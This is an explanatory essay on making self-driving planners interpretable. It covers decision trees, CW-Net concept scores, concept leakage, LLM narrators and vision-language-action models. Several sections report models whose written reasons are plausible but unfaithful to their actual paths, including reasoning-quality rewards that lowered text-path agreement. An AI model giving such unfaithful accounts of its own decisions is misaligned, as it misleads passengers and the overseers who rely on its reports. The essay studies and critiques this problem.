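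If a tree drives better than its network, it may describe that network poorly. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 endpoints performed about as well as their networks on most tasks. On a simulated lunar landing, the tree did much better, possibly because the network had fitted its training too closely. The tree must have chosen differently from the network in situations that mattered. That would be welcome if the tree were replacing the network, but it would make the tree a misleading guide to why the network crashed.

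A decision tree only partly explains a lane change. The path through the tree shows that the car moved left because the rear gap was more than 26 m, but it doesn't show how the reward and the training traffic led to that threshold.

### Training a tree to drive

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a policy by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the result. The yes-or-no tests in a decision tree don't provide a useful gradient, because a small change in a threshold, such as from 26 m to 26.1 m, usually leaves the action the same but occasionally switches it to a different one.

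Earlier researchers trained a "soft" tree, in which each test weighs all the inputs and sends the decision partly down both branches:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w their weights, b the threshold, α the steepness and y the share that goes down the first branch. After training, the researchers kept only the largest weight in each test and made the answer yes or no. This made the tree readable, but it was no longer the same policy they had trained.

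Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, instead make this conversion at every step of training. Their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) always use yes-or-no tests of a single input to make decisions, but training computes the gradients as if the tests were still soft. In one of the paper's examples, a test has inputs 2 and 3, weights 2 and 1, and a threshold of 1. Only the first input counts, because it has the larger weight. The test computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, which is positive, so the tree takes the first branch. A person can read the test as "Is the first input above 0.5?" The gradients still reach both weights, so the second input can replace the first later in training if it proves more useful.

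Each path through the tree ends in short formulas that set continuous controls, such as acceleration and steering. The designers decide how many inputs each formula may use.

### How the trained trees drove

The paper tests ICCTs on six tasks, four of them in driving. Lane Keeping involves only steering, and Single-Lane Ring and Figure-8 involve only acceleration. Multi-Lane Ring is the one with lane changes. The car has to smooth the flow of traffic on a circular road with several lanes, and the results are averages over five training runs:

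| Policy in Multi-Lane Ring | Parameters | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| ICCT, two inputs per formula | 205 | 1,280 |
| ICCT, three inputs per formula | 269 | 1,281 |
| Soft tree converted after training | 77 | 665 |
| Tree fitted once to the largest network's decisions | 1,022 | 503 |
| Tree distilled from the largest network in rounds, without weights | 122 | 1,249 |
| Small network | 221 | 646 |
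| Medium network | 3,266 | 1,240 |
| Largest network | 83,458 | 1,012 |

Paleja and colleagues report that ICCTs beat neural networks by 33% on this task with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The 33% is the best tree's lead over the average of the three networks. Its lead over the medium network is about 3%, and that network has about 12 times as many parameters as the three-input tree. The result is still strong because a readable tree did at least as well as every network. But the distilled tree came close with even fewer parameters, so the results don't show that direct training is much better than careful distillation.

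The paper also demonstrates an ICCT controlling the acceleration of one of 14 robot cars driving in a figure of eight, while a display highlights the active tests. This shows that a tree can run on a physical robot and that the reasons for its actions can be displayed during driving, but the demonstration involved no lane changes.

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, add two simulated motorways that do require lane changes. On a section of Interstate 94 in Michigan, the car joins at the first ramp and leaves at the last. The tree receives 19 numbers, including the distance and speed of the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in each of four lanes. An unsafe lane change is an attempt to merge with too little room ahead or behind, or into a lane that doesn't exist:

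| Policy on I-94 | Parameters | Average reward | Unsafe lane changes in ten drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT, 4 endpoints, two inputs per formula | 49 | 911 | 0 |
| ICCT, 4 endpoints, one input per formula | 33 | 859 | 30 |
| ICCT, 8 endpoints, one input per formula | 69 | 872 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 |
| Largest network | 71,426 | 897 | 3 |

The best tree has three tests and eight short formulas, and anyone can check whether the car behind in the left lane appears in any of them. But the tree with 30 unsafe attempts is just as easy to read, so readability didn't make the trees safe. Ten drives are also few, since a policy that averaged three unsafe lane changes per ten drives would still have about a 5% chance of showing none. On the second motorway, Interstate 280 in California, two of the trees earned significantly more reward than the networks.

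Paleja and colleagues also asked 34 people to work out by hand what the models would do. Participants were faster and more accurate with trees than with a network, and showing the tree as a chart or as a paragraph of text made no significant difference. However, a reader can calculate an output without understanding why it is a good idea. For example, one path in a tree that lands a simulated spacecraft sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2.

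### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Paleja and colleagues apply her argument to driving. A post-hoc explanation may be inaccurate, or may apply only to situations similar to the one it explains. People who rely on it can draw wrong conclusions, and nobody can properly hold the model accountable.

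The fidelity figures support this argument. A surrogate that matched the network in every situation could replace it. Otherwise, the surrogate is wrong in some situations, and its user can't tell which ones without also running the network.

The readable models drove no worse than the networks on the simulated motorways. If they had, the argument for using them would be much weaker. A developer whose planner receives a short table of vehicles should therefore at least try a decision tree before training a network and explaining it afterwards. Three difficulties limit where this advice applies.

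Trees need good inputs, and people usually have to design them. Farooq and Iqbal's trees matched the drones' networks on 78.2% of decisions when given the raw observations, and on 97.9% when given features such as the distance to the nearest target. Time to collision would be a useful feature for lane changes, because a tree that tests distance and speed separately needs many small steps to approximate their ratio. In a student project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) similarly combined the angle of a pole balanced on a cart and the angle's rate of change into one input. A tree at most seven tests deep then kept the pole up in all 50 trials. But the tree switched the force back and forth rapidly where the network had applied it smoothly, and such switching would be unacceptable in a car's steering.

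Designed features can also make a descriptive tree seem to explain the network better than it does. If an engineer supplies time to collision as an input, the tree may use it even if the network never computed anything like it.

Trees also grow with the difficulty of the task. Farooq and Iqbal's trees had about 1,800 tests each, and a VIPER tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. Paleja and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that harder environments may need trees too large for end users to interpret, and dense city traffic could well be such an environment. Size matters less for a single decision, because a passenger or investigator needs to read only one path, and no path through Farooq and Iqbal's trees has more than 15 tests. An approval authority that wants to understand the whole policy would need a program to check it.

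Another approach is to keep the network and use trees to explain only the runtime safety rule that blocks its risky actions, as Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) do in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A single tree for such a rule is often too large to read, so they split it into smaller ones. In their example, an agent is 4 m from an obstacle. The first tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. The second allows only braking because the distance is below 5 m. A third shows that if the agent kept its speed, braking afterwards would not prevent a collision. In a car, trees like these could explain why the safety rule allowed or blocked a lane change, but not why the network selected it.

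Camera images are the hardest case because a test such as "Is this pixel brighter than 0.3?" is easy to read but explains nothing. Bastani and colleagues' Pong network played from images, but their tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers. A car with cameras would likewise need a perception network to produce the list of vehicles for the tree. Alternatively, its designers could keep a network for the decision too and make it base its decisions on named concepts.

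## Making the planner decide through named concepts

A concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", is a label that a person can read and a planner can compute a score for. If the designers pass only these scores to the planner's last step, the planner has to base its choice on them. A network still makes the decision, but a person can see what went into its last step. If a program only displayed the labels beside a planner, they would be another post-hoc explanation that might not match the decision.

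Kenny, Tucker and Shah applied a version of this idea to reinforcement-learning agents in 2023. Their prototype-wrapper network (PW-Net) makes an agent reason from prototypes, which are specific example situations. For the invented lane change, the explanation might be that the traffic closely matched a saved example of a car overtaking a slow truck. An engineer could check whether that example also had a faster car close behind in the left lane. If it didn't, the agent relied on a poor match.

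Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, replaced the examples with types of situation. They developed the resulting Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) at MIT and the autonomous-driving company Motional. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in September 2026, and MIT News summarises it in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The researchers argue that types make the method more robust and show which part of the training data is influencing the car. They concede that the change also loses detail, because CW-Net can report that the car stopped because the scene resembles training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but it can't show what the resemblance consists of.

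### From candidate paths to a choice

Motional's engineers trained CW-Net's planner on 80 hours of expert human driving. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from recorded behaviour, whereas the agent in the running example has a hand-written reward for speed and lane position. The more a path resembles what a person would drive in the same situation, the higher its learned reward. The planner scores whole paths, as the second network in RAD-2 does, rather than single actions such as "left".

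The original planner receives a description of the scene, s, with the road users, the map and the route, and works as follows:

1. A generator proposes several candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ, and a scene encoder turns the scene into a list of numbers, h.
2. A second encoder, E, combines h with each path τᵢ into a further list of numbers, zᵢ.
3. A reward layer, R, turns each zᵢ into a single reward, and the planner picks the path with the highest one.

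CW-Net changes only the reward layer. It puts a concept classifier, C, in its place, followed by a new reward layer, R′:

original planner: rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ))

CW-Net: r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

Training adjusts the classifier C and the new reward layer R′ together. C learns to match labels for the type of scene, such as "close to cyclist", and R′ learns to prefer the path that the original planner picked. Training doesn't change the generator or either encoder, so a developer can add CW-Net to a finished planner without retraining it from scratch. But C can only use information that the original encoders kept. If they discarded information about cyclists, training on cyclist labels can't recover it.

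While the car drives, a dashboard shows the chosen path, its concept scores as percentages, and a map of the objects that the perception system has detected.

### Good driving with poor labels

Kenny and colleagues first tested the planner in simulations based on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at starting from a standstill. In the 2024 version of the paper, adding CW-Net changed every driving measure by less than 1%. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account of the *Nature* paper, also gives a figure of less than 1% but presents it as a comparison with top driving algorithms. The 2024 figure is the one that shows how little the concepts affected driving performance, because it compares the same planner with and without them.

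The labels were much less reliable. On data that the classifier hadn't seen in training, the 2024 version reports these averages over the concepts:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that were correct | 54% |
| Recall | Share of the scenes with a concept that the classifier found | 77% |
| Precision | Share of the scenes it flagged that really had the concept | 23% |
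| F1 | Precision and recall combined, from 0 to 1 | 0.31 |

For "close to cyclist", F1 was 0.00. The 2024 figures don't support MIT News's claim that training CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples made its concepts accurate in a wide range of settings. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the supplementary results of the *Nature* version also contain classification errors.

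A wrong label can still be a faithful explanation. If the planner computes "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road and stops because of it, the label misdescribes the road but correctly identifies why the planner stopped. An engineer looking for the fault needs that information, but a passenger who takes the label as a description of the traffic will be misled.

### Three stops on a closed course

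The road tests took place on a closed course or private lot, with a safety driver at the wheel and an engineer and a researcher in the car. Kenny and colleagues describe three cases, none of which involved a lane change. In each case, the car stopped and the driver's explanation for the stop was wrong.

In one case, the car repeatedly stopped just before a pedestrian pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the dashboard showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver took over and moved the car further away from them, the score fell and the car started driving again. This is fairly good evidence against the driver's theory, but moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else in the scene, so removing the parked cars would have been a cleaner test.

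At another spot, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle in front. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. The two runs were almost identical after the team aligned them in time, with concept scores differing by 1.12 and speeds by 1.6 on a measure that averaged more than 200 for unrelated events. Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle based on its training data.

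The experiment ruled out the cone as the cause of the stop. It supports the stopped-vehicle explanation less directly, because something else at that location could have produced both the high score and the stop. Across all the tests, the car tended to slow down when this score rose above 50%, which supports the explanation but is still a correlation. CW-Net allows a more direct test, in which an engineer saves the scene, sets the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to a low value for every candidate path, and runs the last layer again. If the planner still picks a path that stops, the concept didn't cause the stop.

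The remaining case, which is the most troubling, involved a cyclist. The driver could choose the speed at which to hand over control while approaching the cyclist. The score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout, even though the car stopped safely every time and would have appeared to handle cyclists well. The driver gradually noticed the low score and began handing over at lower speeds.

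Later analysis showed that the driver was right to be careful. Perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and chose paths that would have led to a collision. A separate rule-based safety system overruled the planner and braked. The low score was a useful warning, but it didn't identify the fault. Elsewhere in the 2024 version, Kenny and colleagues suggest that the planner may have had too few training scenes with cyclists, or that the training procedure dealt badly with rare labels. Any of these faults could explain a score below 1%, and each would need a different repair.

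### What people learned from the display

Kenny and colleagues ran an online study with 120 participants, reported in the 2024 version, to test whether the explanations would affect other people as they had affected the driver. Participants followed a simulated sequence of the events in the three cases. One group saw CW-Net's explanation and the other saw a generic one. Both then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a large and statistically significant difference.

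This result is unsurprising, since people who read that a car stopped because of parked vehicles will be less inclined to think it stopped because of a pickup zone. They would probably react the same way if the explanation were false, so the study shows only that people understood and accepted the explanations. Evidence that the explanations were correct has to come from the road tests.

The studies in the *Nature* version come closer to what a safety driver needs, because they tested whether people could predict what the car would do. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed data from 99 participants and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers report that participants predicted the car's behaviour better when given the concepts, including during surprising events in the 99-person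 study.

That study used recordings made on public roads while a person was driving the car. Concepts on a screen can't have caused a human driver's actions, so the improvement isn't evidence that the concepts are causally faithful. A display that named nearby hazards correctly might help people anticipate traffic even if no planner used it. The Rundown also points out that nobody has established whether CW-Net reduces crashes. It cites the researchers' project page, which calls the system a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner, and says drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. The safety driver in the running example would have at most six seconds to do so.

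### Do the concepts account for the whole decision?

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net's causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". The guarantee rests on the formula for r′ᵢ. The last layer receives only concept scores, so any difference in reward between two paths must come from a difference in those scores. This is an advantage over a language model that describes the drive from outside. However, the guarantee doesn't cover all three road tests. The stop beside the parked cars used a variant in which the concept classifier ran in parallel with the original planner, so the scores didn't determine the choice and the explanation was post-hoc.

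Where the guarantee does apply, it covers the numbers that the last layer receives, and these aren't quite what the driver sees. In the 2024 formulas, the layer receives each concept's raw score, c, which the software turns into a percentage for the dashboard. For a single yes-or-no concept, a common conversion is:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−c))

A raw score of −5 converts to a probability of 0.7%, and a raw score of −8 converts to 0.03%. A driver would read both as "no cyclist", but the last layer receives the raw scores, which are different enough that its output can differ between the two cases.

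The dashboard also omits the rejected paths. A score of 80% for "approaching stopped vehicle" on the chosen path doesn't explain why the planner preferred stopping to driving on. In a layer that adds up weighted scores, a concept that scored 80% on both paths can't have affected the choice between them. A contrastive explanation would also need the scores for the best rejected path, which the software has already computed.

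The labels describe types of scene, but the planner uses them to compare candidate paths within the same scene. If the classifier gave every path the same scores, the last layer would give every path the same reward, and the planner couldn't choose between them. The scores therefore have to vary from path to path. Some of this variation fits the labels, since one path may pass closer to a parked car than another, but any other variation is information that the labels don't describe.

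### Concept leakage

Researchers use the term concept leakage when a concept's score carries information beyond what its name suggests. The running example makes it easy to see how this happens. Suppose an engineer adds two concepts to the agent's network, each with a score from 0 to 1, and a last step that computes the margin between left and keep:

margin = −0.2 + 1.2 × (slower vehicle ahead) − 0.4 × (faster car behind on the left)

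With only the truck on the road, correct scores of 1 and 0 give a margin of 1.0. With only the rear car, correct scores give −0.6. Both margins match the original network's. With both vehicles present, correct scores give 0.6, but the original network's margin was 0.3. If training pushes the new version to match the original, the new version can close this gap by lowering the score for "slower vehicle ahead" from 1 to 0.75 whenever there is a car behind on the left. The margin is then −0.2 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.3.

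The match is now perfect, but the explanation is wrong. The truck is as slow as before, but its score has dropped because of the rear car. A safety driver who saw "slower vehicle ahead: 75%" would think the agent was a little unsure about the truck. The display would also understate how much the rear car counted against the lane change.

CW-Net's results give some reason to suspect leakage. Besides the weak concept scores, the 2024 version reports a "ranker accuracy" of 0.94 to 0.95, which appears to measure how often the new last layer picks the path it was trained to pick. If the classifier is often wrong about the type of scene, yet the last layer reproduces the original choice about 19 times in 20, the scores probably carry information that their labels don't describe. This isn't proof, because the classifier finds most of the scenes that do have a concept, and many choices between paths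 may be easy. But the possibility of leakage makes the driving difference of less than 1%, which Tomov presents as a key strength, less reassuring, because a planner that really had to decide from a handful of imprecise labels would probably drive somewhat worse.

An engineer can look for leakage in two ways. One is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the last layer and repeat the driving tests. If the car drives much worse, the planner was relying on the fine differences between scores. The other is to change one thing in the scene and check whether any scores change that shouldn't. In the example above, deleting the rear car would reveal the leakage by raising the score for "slower vehicle ahead" from 0.75 to 1.

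### Causes outside the concept layer

Even without leakage, an investigator would want to know why a concept's score was high. In the phantom stop, for example, "approaching stopped vehicle" explains the braking but not the false detection. An engineer could look for its cause by applying perturbation saliency to the concept's score, but this part of the explanation would be post-hoc.

The car's behavior can also have causes earlier or later in the software. The last layer can only choose among the paths that the generator proposes. Kenny and colleagues left out a fourth road-test case because the generator had caused the braking. Similarly, if a lane-change planner's generator never proposed a path into the left lane, the concept scores couldn't explain why the car stayed behind the truck.

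The backup system that braked for the cyclist acts after the planner, so the concept scores don't cover it either. The display correctly showed that the planner wasn't responding to a cyclist, but it didn't explain why the car braked. A driver who assumed the display explained the car's movements might have looked for the reason among the other concepts. The vehicle therefore needs to record separately whether a runtime safety rule has replaced the planner's choice, and show this next to the concepts.

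### A proposal for lane changes

The CW-Net tests don't show which concepts a lane-change planner would need. The concepts listed below are a proposal for an agent like the one in the running example, and their thresholds are invented. Each definition uses quantities that a simulator can calculate, so a program could label the training data.

| Proposed concept | Definition for labelling | Invented lane change |
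|---|---|---|
| Slower vehicle ahead | Time to collision under 10 s in own lane | Yes (8 s) |
| Left lane free ahead | No vehicle within 60 m | Yes |
| Faster car behind on the left | Would arrive within 8 s at constant speeds | Yes (6 s) |
| Driver behind would have to brake hard | Over 4 m/s² according to a stated driver model | Yes with the original IDM, no with the corrected one |
| Lane change needed for the route | Exit or end of lane within 1 km | Unknown |

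The concepts about neighbouring lanes would need separate versions for the right lane. A single concept such as "unsafe gap" would be easier to display, but an engineer couldn't tell from it which gap was too small.

The engineer would freeze the network's two layers of 256 units, train a classifier to turn their output into the concepts, and train a new last layer to turn the concepts into five action scores. This avoids one of CW-Net's difficulties, because the last layer has separate weights for each action and can therefore score the actions differently even when the concepts describe only the scene. If the layer only adds up weighted concept scores, the difference between its weights for moving left and for keeping the lane shows how much each concept counted for or against the lane change.

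Before training, the engineer should check that the agent's inputs include the information each concept needs. The table of positions and speeds doesn't list exits, so a score for "lane change needed for the route" would be as uninformative as the cyclist score was in the road tests. The same would be true of "faster car behind on the left" under the simulator's default setting for rear vehicles.

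Leaving a concept out is risky too. If the list had nothing about cars behind, the last layer would either lack that information, making the agent drive worse, or receive it through leakage in some other score. An engineer could check which happens by removing the two concepts about the rear car and retraining the new layers. If the agent still responded correctly to rear cars, the remaining concepts would have to be passing on information that their names don't mention.

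Average accuracy would hide mistakes, as average fidelity does for decision trees, because faster cars close behind may be rare in the training traffic. The developer should report each concept's precision and recall in the seconds before a lane change. For "faster car behind on the left", a low score when the car is there is more serious than a false alarm. A false alarm might make the agent wait behind the truck unnecessarily, but a miss could send it into the path of a car that the display shows as absent.

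## Explaining the manoeuvre in words

A passenger can take in a sentence more easily than a row of concept scores. Here are two sentences that a car might offer for the invented lane change:

- "I moved left because the lane was clear."
- "I moved left to drive faster than the truck, although a faster car was 30 m behind in that lane."

Both are fluent, and many passengers would probably find the shorter one more reassuring. The evidence from earlier sections favours the longer one:

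| Evidence | "The lane was clear" | "To drive faster, although a car was behind" |
|---|---|---|
| The input table lists a car 30 m behind on the left | False, unless "clear" means clear ahead | True |
| Without that car, the margin for moving left rises from 0.3 to 1.0 | Omits something that counted against the move | Mentions it |
| Left beats keep by 1.2 on speed and loses by 0.7 on collisions | Omits the speed gain | Fits |
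| With no other vehicles, the agent keeps its lane | A clear lane isn't enough to make it move | Fits, since there is no truck to pass |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the short sentence, because the agent stays in its lane on an empty road, where the left lane is completely clear.

If the simulator's default setting had hidden the rear car from the agent, "the lane was clear" would describe the agent's input correctly, and the longer sentence would wrongly suggest that the agent had taken the car into account. An investigator can't tell which sentence is faithful from a video of the traffic alone, and also needs the input table.

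The value of a written explanation depends on how the software produces it. A language model can narrate a decision after the agent has made it, or put computed evidence about the decision into words. Some driving models write out their reasoning before they output a path.

### Narrating a finished decision

In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) combined a driving agent with a language model that talks to the passenger. The agent is a duelling double deep Q-network, a DQN variant designed to train more stably and overestimate Q-values less. It drives on a simulated city road with one lane in each direction, so it never changes lanes. Every second it picks one of seven speed changes, from −3 to +3 m/s.

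The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, turns a passenger's request into "fast", "comfort" or "stop" and asks for confirmation. During the drive, it compares the request with the agent's action and a written summary of the surroundings to decide whether the passenger needs an explanation. It should offer one only if the car is clearly going against the request, or delaying it, for a safety reason. Its explanations are one or two sentences long.

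The language model doesn't receive the Q-values. Its instructions are to give "the most safety-relevant nearby reason" in a friendly and reassuring tone. If the car slows down near a red light, the explanation will probably mention the light, whatever made the network choose that action.

A more capable language model wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose two agents both move left in the running example, but only one takes the rear car into account. A narrator that receives only the request, the surroundings and the action gets identical input in both cases, so it can give a faithful account of the rear car's role only by luck.

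Braoui and colleagues present one incorrect explanation as a case where explanations were most effective. The car sped up, and the explanation was that it was accelerating "to smoothly merge with traffic ahead". But the agent couldn't steer, and there was no second lane to merge into.

The system classified 32 of 33 requests correctly, but it made one potentially serious error when it read a request to stop as a request for comfort. Neither the fast nor the comfort agent collided with anything in 25 test runs. Braoui and colleagues assessed the timing and content of the explanations only qualitatively, and found that explaining small speed changes added little.

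An earlier system, *HighwayLLM* (Yildirim, Dagda and Fallah, 2024), did deal with lane changes. A DQN chose whether the vehicle should move left, move right or keep its lane. A language model then received this command, the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and three similar recorded trajectories, and returned the next three points of the path with a reason. The reasons in the paper's sample lane change mostly repeat the command or discuss the edges of the road. According to one, there is no immediate danger of a collision because the vehicle ahead is slower than the ego vehicle, but that difference in speed makes a collision more likely.

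Yildirim and colleagues measured collisions, speed and response time, but not whether the reasons were true:

| System | Average collisions | Average speed (km/h) | Response time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without a language model | 3.84 | 100.8 | 0.002 |
| Language model plans the path | 2.00 | 121.3 | 6.79 |
| Language model must agree to each lane change | 0.28 | 111.3 | 2.89 |

The drop to 0.28 is large, but it isn't evidence that the explanations are correct. Requiring a second vote before every lane change could prevent collisions even if the reasons given for the votes were nonsense. The delay is also a problem, because in the running example the car behind would have arrived before the language model finished planning the path.

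### Putting computed evidence into words

A language model can give more information about the actual decision if it receives the results of an analysis. *TalkToAgent* uses this approach. One language-model module reads the user's question and chooses a tool, such as SHAP values, a breakdown of expected rewards or a simulation of alternative actions or policies. Another explains the resulting charts, and three more write, check and debug any code needed for the analysis.

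The system was tested on an agent that controls water levels in four connected tanks, not on a car. With GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples in its instructions, it chose the right type of analysis for 97.5% of 90 questions, compared with 88.7% when it used a much smaller model. Writing code for an alternative policy was harder, and the debugging module reduced the number of attempts and failures. The final explanations were assessed only qualitatively, as in Braoui and colleagues' work, and the system could still describe a chart inaccurately after choosing the right one.

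For the lane change, the language model could receive the action scores, the reward breakdown and the result of moving the rear car closer. It might then write: "The agent chose left because the expected speed advantage of 1.2 outweighed 0.7 in extra collision penalty and 0.2 for changing lanes. It would have kept its lane if the rear car had been at 26 m." Every number can be checked against a stored result.

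The language model may add claims the evidence doesn't support. For example, it might write "The agent judged the gap to be safe" when the agent only accepted a higher expected collision cost. The module that writes *TalkToAgent*'s explanations has instructions to relate results to how the physical system works, which helps users but also makes such additions more likely. For a few standard questions, a fixed sentence with blanks for the numbers would be safer and wouldn't need a language model.

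A sentence that reports every number from an analysis correctly will still be wrong if the analysis is wrong. For example, if the collision estimate is wrong because the simulated drivers always braked in time, the sentence will include the wrong estimate with no sign of doubt.

### Writing a reason before the path

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and outputs both text and a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* writes a short piece of reasoning, then computes the path from that text, the images and the car's recent motion. Generating roughly 40 tokens (words or parts of words) takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needs to produce a plan.

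The model learned to write reasons from 700,000 video segments. For a lane change, the labelled moment is half a second before the car starts to leave the centre of its lane. Human annotators could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before that moment, so they could not explain a decision by something that happened later. GPT-5 and similar models labelled most of the data under similar instructions. The labels record what an observer thought had caused the manoeuvre, but the driver may have had other reasons. A model that imitates them learns to write plausible explanations of human driving, which may not describe how it computes its own path.

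Since the text comes before the path, it can influence the path. But the part of the model that computes the path also receives the images and the recent motion, so the text might not affect the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, notes that some instead produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text.

NVIDIA's developers used reinforcement learning to bring the text and the path into agreement. Software converts the planned path into basic movements, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The model earns 1 if the two match in both steering and speed, and 0 otherwise. Text that the software can't interpret also earns 0. A separate reward comes from another AI model, which grades the reasoning from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. The paper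 reports these results for a small version of the model:

| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement of text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows that explanations can become more plausible but less faithful. When training rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, regardless of what the car was going to do, the grade rose by almost half, but the text matched the path less often than before.

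Rewarding agreement fixed much of this mismatch, but the agreement score doesn't test anything an explanation says after "because". Both sentences about the invented lane change say that the car moved left, so both would match its steering equally well. A model can also earn the reward by adjusting its text to suit a path it would have chosen anyway.

Foutter and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that agreement is necessary but not sufficient. They distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. In their human evaluation of a driving model, better reasoning didn't consistently go with better paths. They then trained a planner for faithfulness and report that it scored 4% higher on their measure than one trained with existing alignment methods and 18% higher than one trained to reduce path errors.

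### Changing the words to see whether the path changes

If the written reason helps to produce the path, changing the reason should change the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited a model's text, left the images unchanged and measured how far the path moved. Because any rewording might move the path, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. They also blanked out the cameras for comparison.

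For scenes in which the text committed to left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side. The results for two of the models on the same set of recorded drives were:

| Test | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Path ended on the stated side | 66 of 74 scenes | 71 of 155 scenes |
| Average shift after deleting the text | 0.67 m | Under 0.01 m |
| Average shift after rewriting the decision | 0.26 m | 0.64 m |
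| Average shift after negating the decision | 0.04 m | 0.60 m |
| Average shift after blanking the cameras | 2.58 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but negating the stated decision hardly changed the path. Deleting the text had a much larger effect, so the path seems to depend more on the presence of some text than on the particular decision stated. Checking only whether the text and path agreed would not have revealed this.

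Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, was also trained with reinforcement learning. Its path responded more to the content of the text, but the stated direction predicted the side on which the path ended no better than chance. This result may understate how well the text and path agreed, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the sideways position of the path's end. A small move to the left on a road that bends right could therefore count as a contradiction.

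They also edited the images to remove the object that a model's text gave as the reason for its manoeuvre. The new text no longer mentioned the object in any of the cases they evaluated, but the path didn't always match the manoeuvre in the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left" while its path stayed about the same.

Other studies disagree about whether Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affects its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasons that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either the images or its recent motion, and the text had no measurable influence. VLADriveBench, a simulator study, found that the model's reasoning does shape its actions. Manalu and colleagues' result lies in between, since rewriting the decision moved the path about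 a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Because the evidence is divided, a developer should run the test on the exact model in the car, using scenes just before lane changes.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found an even weaker link between text and path in models they trained themselves. When they replaced the decision in a model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, its planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. A version trained without images or written reasoning scored 92.92, apparently by extrapolating from the car's speed, past positions and route. Decisions can change without much effect on the average score, because two different paths may both score well. Another test compared text and path directly by mirroring the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every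 sample they inspected, the text still supported the correct direction while the path went the other way.

Reinforcement learning didn't repair the link between text and path in these models. However, Song and colleagues rewarded accurate positions and speeds and the correct text format, but didn't reward agreement between text and path, so their result doesn't rule out the kind of improvement NVIDIA reports.

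### Using words as a check

A written reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the manoeuvre. A passenger who has asked to go faster and feels the car brake can understand "There is a red light ahead" and look up to check whether it's true. Few passengers could use a SHAP value. Written reasons may also lead passengers to trust the car too much, but that is a separate problem.

A written explanation also contains claims that software can check. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) treat the text as a specification for the path, so that a mismatch can serve as a warning. They collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They first judged the text without looking at the path, and counted it as reliable only if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a reason that supported the manoeuvre.

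A third of the texts failed, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. Lane changes were among the worst cases:

| Stated decision | Reliable texts |
|---|---|
| Keep the lane | 61 of 75 |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Change lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 |

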